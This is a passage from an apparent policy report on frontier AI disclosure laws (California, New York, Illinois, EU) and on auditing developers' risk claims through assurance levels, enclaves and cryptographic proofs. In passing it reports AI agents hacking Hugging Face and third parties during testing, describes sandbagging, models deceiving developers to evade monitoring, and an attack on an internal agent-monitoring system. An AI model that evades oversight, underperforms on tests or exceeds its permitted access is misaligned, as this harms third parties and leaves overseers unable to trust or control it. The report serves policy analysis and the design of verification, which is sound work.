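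In three of the four cases, the developer makes the first judgment about itself. This is least worrying for Article 53(2) and the Model Openness Framework, because the evidence is public and anyone can try to download the weights or read the licence. The framework has no central authority and relies on users to report false claims. Under the Code, outsiders may see neither the comparison nor the information behind it.

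None of these arrangements works mainly as a trigger, although that is the most forgiving of the three roles. The Department of Energy's clause comes closest, because missing documents can lead to a demand for more testing.

The same release can also get very different results. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations and publishes the weights under a standard open-source licence, with a two-page model card that describes the architecture and how to use the model. The company publishes no test results, data or code.

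The company would probably qualify for the EU's exemption. A US agency that downloaded the model under its licence wouldn't have to apply M-26-04. If the agency bought access through a vendor instead, the two pages would probably count as the model card, and the vendor would need to add only a use policy, a user guide and an inbox. But the model wouldn't qualify for any class under the Model Openness Framework, because it lacks evaluation results and a data card. Another company couldn't rely on the Code's assumption of visibility to use it as a reference model.

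For closed frontier models, existing rules make even fewer distinctions. No closed model can reach Class III or qualify under Article 53(2), however much its developer discloses about safety, and M-26-04's minimum does not distinguish a thin system card from a detailed one. But a footnote to the memorandum allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare competing offers, if they list this among the evaluation criteria when they invite bids. They could then give a vendor credit for the quality of its documents as well as for having them.

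## What do frontier AI laws require developers to disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU each have a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they handle severe risks. Whether a developer is covered depends on compute, sometimes combined with revenue, so the laws mostly create duties to disclose rather than transparency thresholds. But a regulator that wanted a transparency threshold would probably build on the documents developers already write to comply with these laws.

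Only California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. However, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Illinois law's framework and audit duties start in 2028.

| | California | New York (as amended) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
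|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Modelled on California | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for systemic risk (presumed from 10^25 operations) |
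| What the public gets | Safety framework, report at release | The same | The same | Summary of training content and, under the Code, some summaries of safety documents |
| What only government gets | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Technical documentation on request, full safety framework and model report, incident reports |
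| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws | The same | Possible in published documents, but auditors see the full text | None in the AI Office's copy of the model report, unless national security law requires them |
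| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws are similar by design. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two.

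Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three states' laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. For disclosure, the second description seems more accurate, because a developer that follows the strictest version of each duty will largely comply with all three.

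### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has several additional duties.

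The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

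A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

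Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include seven basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card can serve as the report.

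The public doesn't see what a large developer learns about risk from internal use of its models. The developer must send a summary of any assessment of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records law. Read literally, this duty doesn't require the developer to send anything if it has made no assessment. However, the developer's framework must describe how it assesses this risk, so skipping the assessment could breach the duty to comply with the framework.

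Finally, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The definition is surprisingly narrow. It includes:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
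- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt. The definition also helps explain why the state did not consider the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face reportable. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage fits none of the first three categories, and the fourth covers only deception of the developer.

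From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymise and combine the figures, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but probably not which companies had them.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects, while a Californian one must describe how the company "approaches" them. Under the New York law, a developer also has only 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

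New York's law also sets a transparency threshold. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people, but it includes nothing about what the developer's models can do.

The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that will administer the law, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might use this wording to add questions about safety, although a developer could object that every item named in the law concerns identity. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to specify what a framework must contain.

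LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the same main documents for Illinois: a published framework and a report before each release. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that incident reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the law's most distinctive feature is a yearly independent audit, for which the developer must provide unredacted versions of whatever it has published.

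### What the EU requires

The EU divides information between more recipients than the US states do. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and a shorter set for companies that build the model into their own products. Some open-source models are exempt. The Code of Practice combines the two sets in a Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or those companies.

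Companies using the model get the information they need, such as its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers disclose training compute and energy use only to the authorities. The authorities get information only if they request it, so a developer could complete the whole form without any official reading it.

The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The AI Office's template covers the main datasets, the websites from which the developer collected the most material, and any use of customer data or AI-generated data. The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders, and readers would learn very little from it about whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

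For models with systemic risk, the most informative document is confidential. A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

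These requirements should now give European officials something close to two of the things that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards: sample questions and a statement of what would have changed the developer's conclusion. The public may not receive these, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

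European regulators are entitled to much more detail about risk than California's, but California's law gives the public a firmer right to at least a summary.

The Code also defines incidents more broadly than California does. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

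Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it has to show compliance in some other way, and the details above don't bind it.

### Models that fall outside the laws

California's SB 53 requires a report at release for each frontier model, not for everything a frontier developer releases. It therefore probably doesn't require one for most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Kaplan says fell below the compute threshold. However, Kaplan may not have counted operations the way the law does. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but it could presumably stop publishing them for smaller models without breaking this part of the law.

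The EU's training compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The EU AI Act therefore presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California requires no report on it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that legal definitions have to keep up with the technology, and warns that overly broad definitions impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. To help keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

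Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original law defined large developers by compute and the amended one uses revenue, which narrows the group with the additional duties. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than compute, at least for listed companies. But a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it has much revenue would have only the basic duties.

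The penalty provisions in California and New York name only large frontier developers, so the gap between large and smaller developers is wider than it looks. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the seven basic facts and report incidents, but neither provision sets a fine for failing to do so.

### How detailed does a disclosure have to be?

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for disclosures, as the California State Assembly's analysis noted. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but states that this isn't required.

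California would require a large developer to disclose only a summary of the invented 60-novice trial described earlier. The sentence "We compared two groups of 30 novices and found no significant difference" would probably be enough, although readers couldn't tell from it that the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

The law does have an indirect check on quality, since it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company wrote "our model gives novices no meaningful help", the attorney general could argue that such a small trial doesn't support the claim. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This check works better against overconfident claims than against silence, because a company that reports less has less to defend.

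The rules on redaction have a similar weakness. A developer that redacts part of a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions are sensible, but they apply only to redactions. A developer that has to write only a summary can leave out awkward details without having to explain the omission.

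New York's requirement that frameworks be written "in detail" should make them more detailed, but the state still requires only summaries in the report published at release. How much detail frameworks need will depend on how the Department of Financial Services and the courts interpret the phrase.

The most thorough study of these choices is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California has to make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect these decisions to shape for years how the state manages AI risk. They also point out that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, so a lenient reading of it in California could spread.

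Singer and colleagues say the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

Disclosures should be detailed enough to help legislators decide what to do next. A summary without methods or numbers is nearly useless for this, since legislators can't tell a strong result from a weak one. By this standard, SB 53, as written, requires too little. The study's recommendations partly support this conclusion, since they include strengthening California's system for evaluation and assessment and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

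The study's contributors know the subject from several perspectives, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. After finishing their work on the study, one contributor joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### A dispute about compliance

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a dispute about the law can become a dispute about the wording of a company's framework. This happened in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

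OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe this one could. It told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law.

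Because both the framework and the system card were public, outsiders could compare them and raise a specific objection. But they couldn't settle it, because they had to rely on OpenAI's own tests to judge whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. Whether this mattered also depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. A company in this position can later clarify the sentence in its own favour, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

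The Midas Project could not take the case to court under SB 53 either, because only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. New York and Illinois can't have enforced their laws yet, since neither has taken effect. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3%). A large developer is unlikely to change its disclosures just to avoid a Californian fine. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger incentive.

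### A light standard or a demanding one?

Anthropic argued for a light standard in July 2025, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It proposed requiring only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and suggested cut-offs such as annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Under the proposal, it would be illegal for developers to lie about their compliance. Anthropic said the government should not prescribe the details, because evaluation methods can go out of date within months and rigid rules would hinder the use of better methods.

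SB 53 follows this design fairly closely, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Anthropic already published such documents, so the law required little change from it and made its competitors publish them too. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and people without that interest also make it. John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

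Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues the opposite. The group's main complaint is that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who said the bill "does a little, not enough". In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group's first condition for any federal law is that developers alone must not set the safety standards.

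The text of SB 53 supports the critics on verification, because it gives public bodies few tools to check companies' claims. Singer and colleagues nonetheless describe its approach as one that empowers public bodies to do so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, and the attorney general can sue, but nothing in the law lets either of them routinely inspect a company or test a model. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a complaint from outside government, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted.

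The two sides may disagree less about detail than they seem to. Anthropic's objection applies much more strongly to rules that prescribe particular tests, which go out of date quickly, than to rules about what a report on any test must include. The STREAM criterion on uncertainty, for example, will make as much sense for next year's tests as for this year's. The EU's Code similarly requires random samples from each evaluation without specifying which evaluations a company must run.

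Reporting rules do become somewhat outdated. A law that had copied the first version of STREAM in 2025 would not have covered tests for loss of control. A regulator with the power to update the rules could fix such gaps faster than a legislature, which is an advantage of New York's arrangement over California's.

It isn't clear that any of these requirements will become a national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well, but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

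California may soon go beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the power to shut a system down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The standards and oversight would partly address the complaints of Americans for Responsible Innovation, but how far would depend on who writes the standards and what the third parties are allowed to see.

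## How much access does an outsider need to check a risk claim?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, it could compare two public documents but couldn't examine the tests behind them. It would have needed much less additional access to confirm that OpenAI ran a certain test than to confirm that a model is safe.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and if evidence and arguments can show how likely it is to be true. Such verification rarely produces certainty. They borrow a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that separates the claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Any part of a developer's case that the developer does not justify is an assumption.

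They also warn that narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, although people usually care more about the general ones. For example, a score on one safety test is fairly easy to check, but the claim that a system is safe is harder to check.

### Making a claim precise enough to test

Suppose a developer claims that one of its smaller models cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The example uses a smaller model because several leading developers would struggle to make this claim about their strongest ones. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing.

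Almost every word needs a definition. "Reliably" could mean one attempt in two or one in fifty. "Novel" could mean a newly discovered flaw or a known technique against a new target, and "assist" could mean anything from explaining an idea to carrying out the attack. A testable version might be that the model, with its refusals switched off and ordinary hacking tools available, failed in all 60 attempts at tasks that involve finding an unpublished flaw. (The figures in this example are invented.)

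This is evidence for the general claim, but the developer still needs to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that its testers got the best out of the model, and that 60 failures are enough. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the test is compatible with a success rate that high. An attacker who could try 100 times at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The result therefore supports the claim if "reliably" refers to a single attempt, but not if it refers to many attempts.

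### Reading a result, reproducing it and ruling out a trick

Someone who only reads the result can check the arithmetic and the argument, but has to trust the developer about what happened in the test. Someone who reruns the test can also check that it gives the reported result. Rerunning it still isn't enough if the developer selected or staged the result.

A developer can make a model look much safer by selecting which results to report. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and the developer tests it in batches of five attempts. Each batch has a 33% chance of containing no successes (0.8^5). If the developer runs five batches and reports only the one with the fewest successes, there is an 86% chance that the reported batch has none. An outsider who repeats one batch has a 33% chance of also seeing no successes and wrongly confirming the result. More repetitions would expose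 this, but they wouldn't reveal that a developer ran ten different tests and published only the three that went well. An outsider would need a complete list of the tests to discover that, and only the company's records contain one.

A test result is staged when the tested system differs from the real one in a way that matters. The developer might give outsiders a weaker version than the one it deploys. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test wouldn't expose either problem, because the outsider would get the same misleading result every time.

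### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights and activations (the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer). Gray-box access covers some of the internals.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is especially useful for checking the cyberattack claim. If a little extra training makes the model good at hacking, it probably already had much of the relevant ability, even if it scored poorly before.

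A further category, outside-the-box access, covers the developer's methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor needs this access to detect selective reporting, because someone with all of a model's weights could still not know about tests the developer left out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum needn't be sufficient. But the paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee fails if the model sandbags or the developer later connects it to new tools.

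### Why publication isn't enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for matching access to confidence. Miles Brundage is also the first author of the 2020 paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency alone can't support well-founded trust in frontier developers, for three main reasons. Many of the relevant details are confidential, often rightly so. Most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. And companies have a conflict of interest when they check their own work, so readers can't tell from a public document whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

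They expect the problem to get worse. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally, and they may publish less about safeguards as criminals get better at exploiting the details. Systems in which several models work together will also be harder to understand from their final output, and more capable models will be better at hiding what they can do.

Even an accurate public report can mislead people who apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds, all of which could affect the cyberattack claim:

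- The developer has a stronger internal model, and the claim is true only of the public one.
- The developer later gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter, so the system that people use is no longer the one in the report.
- The model can't carry out an attack alone, but it can as part of an agent that chains many steps together.
- The public product has good safeguards, but the weights are poorly protected, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

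The argument for access has limits. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper also focuses on closed-weight models, and only part of it applies to models that anyone can download.

Outsiders can check some claims from published material alone. Taylor, who runs Axiomatic AI, contrasts the hacking incidents with an OpenAI system's mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or how many failed attempts they discarded, though both matter a great deal for the cyberattack claim.

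Brundage and colleagues want detailed transparency requirements alongside audits, partly so that companies make claims significant enough to be worth verifying.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how much confidence an audit can give. It doesn't measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
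|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of compute use and decisions, staff across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
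| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major secret training runs, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Sabotaged monitoring, compromised hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

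The labels are a little imprecise. "Black-box" access at AAL-1 gives auditors considerably more than an ordinary customer gets, including the model's chain of thought, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the ability to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. Their figure for the top level looks low, since AAL-4 requires several independent audit teams and the disassembly of sample chips to check for tampering. An AAL-2 audit would have added at least a tenth to the roughly $10 million that IBM spent on training Granite 3.0 8B. A company that spends billions on computing would hardly notice the fee, and would probably worry more about staff time and leaks.

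They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Following the cyberattack claim through the levels

In the system card, the developer publishes its claim and the result of its 60 attempts. An outsider can conclude that the developer has made a fairly specific statement and would take a legal risk by lying. The outsider has to trust the developer on everything else, including whether the tests took place, which version it tested and what it left out.

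If the model is publicly available, outsiders can also try to prove the claim wrong. Repeatedly getting the model to carry out new attacks would refute the claim, but failing to do so would show much less, because the public version has its safeguards on and a better-funded attacker might try harder.

**AAL-1.** Auditors spend three weeks with several versions of the model. They run tests the developer hasn't seen, try to break the model's safeguards, read the documents they receive and interview key staff. Brundage and colleagues use the cyberattack claim as their example of a conclusion at this level. In the example, auditors report that in three weeks of API access (a connection for sending requests to the model), they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

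An outsider may conclude that the model has no hacking ability that a competent team would quickly notice. This is a much weaker claim than the developer's "cannot", but it comes from people who chose their own tests. They must still trust that the model they tested remotely is the one the company deploys, that the company described its training accurately, and that the company has no other model the claim should cover. They could also miss a capability that takes months of work to draw out.

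At AAL-2, auditors work over several months to rerun a sample of the developer's hacking tests, look for sandbagging using the model's internals as an aid, and compare statistical signatures to check that the deployed model is the one they examined. They also read release checklists and minutes of decisions, and ask staff whether the company follows its rules in practice.

An outsider can now conclude that the developer ran the sampled tests as described and that the result applies to the deployed model. The developer will find it harder to hide selective reporting, but auditors can still miss results outside their sample. Suppose the developer has records of 200 test runs, four with alarming results. If auditors pick 20 at random, they will miss all four about 65% of the time. They could do better by concentrating on tests of hacking, but they would still be assuming that the list of 200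 is complete. At this level, auditors must still trust that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors have full access to the internals of every model and follow the company for years. They can fine-tune a model to see whether its hacking ability improves, and automated monitoring warns them if the developer changes the system. They also compare the company's total compute with its declared uses.

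An outsider may conclude that the evidence covers all of the company's major models and is still current. This resolves most of the abstraction errors, but the outsider must still trust that the monitoring equipment works, the chips are genuine, and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

At **AAL-4**, several independently chosen audit teams check each other's assumptions. They inspect data centres at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and try to defeat their own verification systems. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

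An outsider may conclude that the company almost certainly hasn't trained a secret version of its model for hacking or concealed important results. The outsider now has to take very little about the company's honesty on trust.

But even AAL-4 doesn't prove that the model cannot help with a novel attack. No set of tasks covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and an honest developer and auditors could all overlook a way of using the model. Higher levels give more confidence that the evidence is genuine and complete, but people still have to judge whether it supports the general claim.

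The sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* reflect this. Only the AAL-1 example is about whether a model can help with cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 example, auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-3 example concerns undisclosed training runs, and the AAL-4 example concerns compliance with limits on fine-tuning. The claims become narrower as confidence rises, which is broadly consistent with the 2020 paper.

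### Progress since January

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They forecast that AAL-2 would be ready in early to mid-2026 if there was investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with significant investment, but called both dates uncertain.

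Auditors have since gained deeper access, though only briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits on which outsiders worked inside a company with access similar to its employees'. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had hacked Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

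These visits don't exactly match any of the four levels. The evaluators saw things that an AAL-1 auditor wouldn't, but only in one part of the company and for a few days or weeks. AAL-2 calls for months of work on a wider range of systems and practices. The forecast was about when such audits would be feasible, so a lack of completed ones doesn't refute it. But neither visit shows that AAL-2 was feasible by the middle of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host more embedded evaluators, which could change this.

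Most outside evaluators had no such access. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, third-party evaluators up to September 2026 typically still tested a version of a model through an API. This seriously limits their ability to check claims about cyberattacks. The hack of Hugging Face depended on whether OpenAI could contain its own agents, which evaluators can't determine by testing the model through an API.

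### Tools for checking without seeing everything

The information that would convince an auditor is often what a company most wants to protect. Arms control inspectors have long faced this problem, since a close look at a warhead can reveal how to build one. One solution is to vet auditors carefully and divide the secrets among them. Another is to use technology that confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it.

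**Secure computing environments.** A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. For the cyberattack claim, it could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only a score.
2. The developer supplies the model's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the hacking tasks.
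3. The chip decrypts both inside the enclave and runs the program.
4. The chip signs the score to confirm that it came from the agreed program.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train its next model on the tasks because it never sees them. The signature in the last step is a form of remote attestation, in which the hardware uses a built-in secret key to certify which software is running.

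In 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted that enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have since introduced or announced enclaves for AI hardware. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the method in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. It worked, but so far only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

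Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken some enclaves. A realistic hacking test may require an agent to work for hours across a network of target computers, which is much harder to run inside an enclave than a list of questions.

**Cryptographic proofs.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and can't later swap in different weights that match it. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

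A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes, or about 0.39 seconds per token. Newer systems may be much faster. One vendor reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but the figures are hard to compare because the hardware and settings differ.

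Proofs of training are further behind. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about four weeks to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still treats getting beyond toy training workloads as a goal. An AAL-3 audit is supposed to include cryptographic records of training, so early 2027 looks optimistic for that part of the audit.

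Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed model does on inputs an auditor chooses, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations of one such check take about two minutes.

A proof covers only the computation someone has specified. It could show that a certain model gave certain answers to 60 hacking tasks, but not that these were the right tasks.

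It is hard to prove that a secret training run didn't happen, but compute accounting could help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue signed receipts for their work. If the receipts account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, little is left for undisclosed work.

Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10^26 operations in three months, and receipts account for 97% of that. A secret run on those chips could have used at most 3 × 10^24 operations. This rules out a new model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the remainder would be more than enough to fine-tune an existing model for hacking. The method also doesn't cover chips that the auditors don't know about.

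Auditors can do a rough version of this today with a company's own records. Reliable receipts would require hardware that is hard to tamper with, and the accounting is difficult. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. If the method matured, it would also help outsiders apply ordinary compute thresholds.

Some dangerous actions leave hardly any trace in such records. An employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. This is why Brundage and colleagues want rewards for whistleblowers as well as better cryptography.

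### Publication or access as the basis of a threshold

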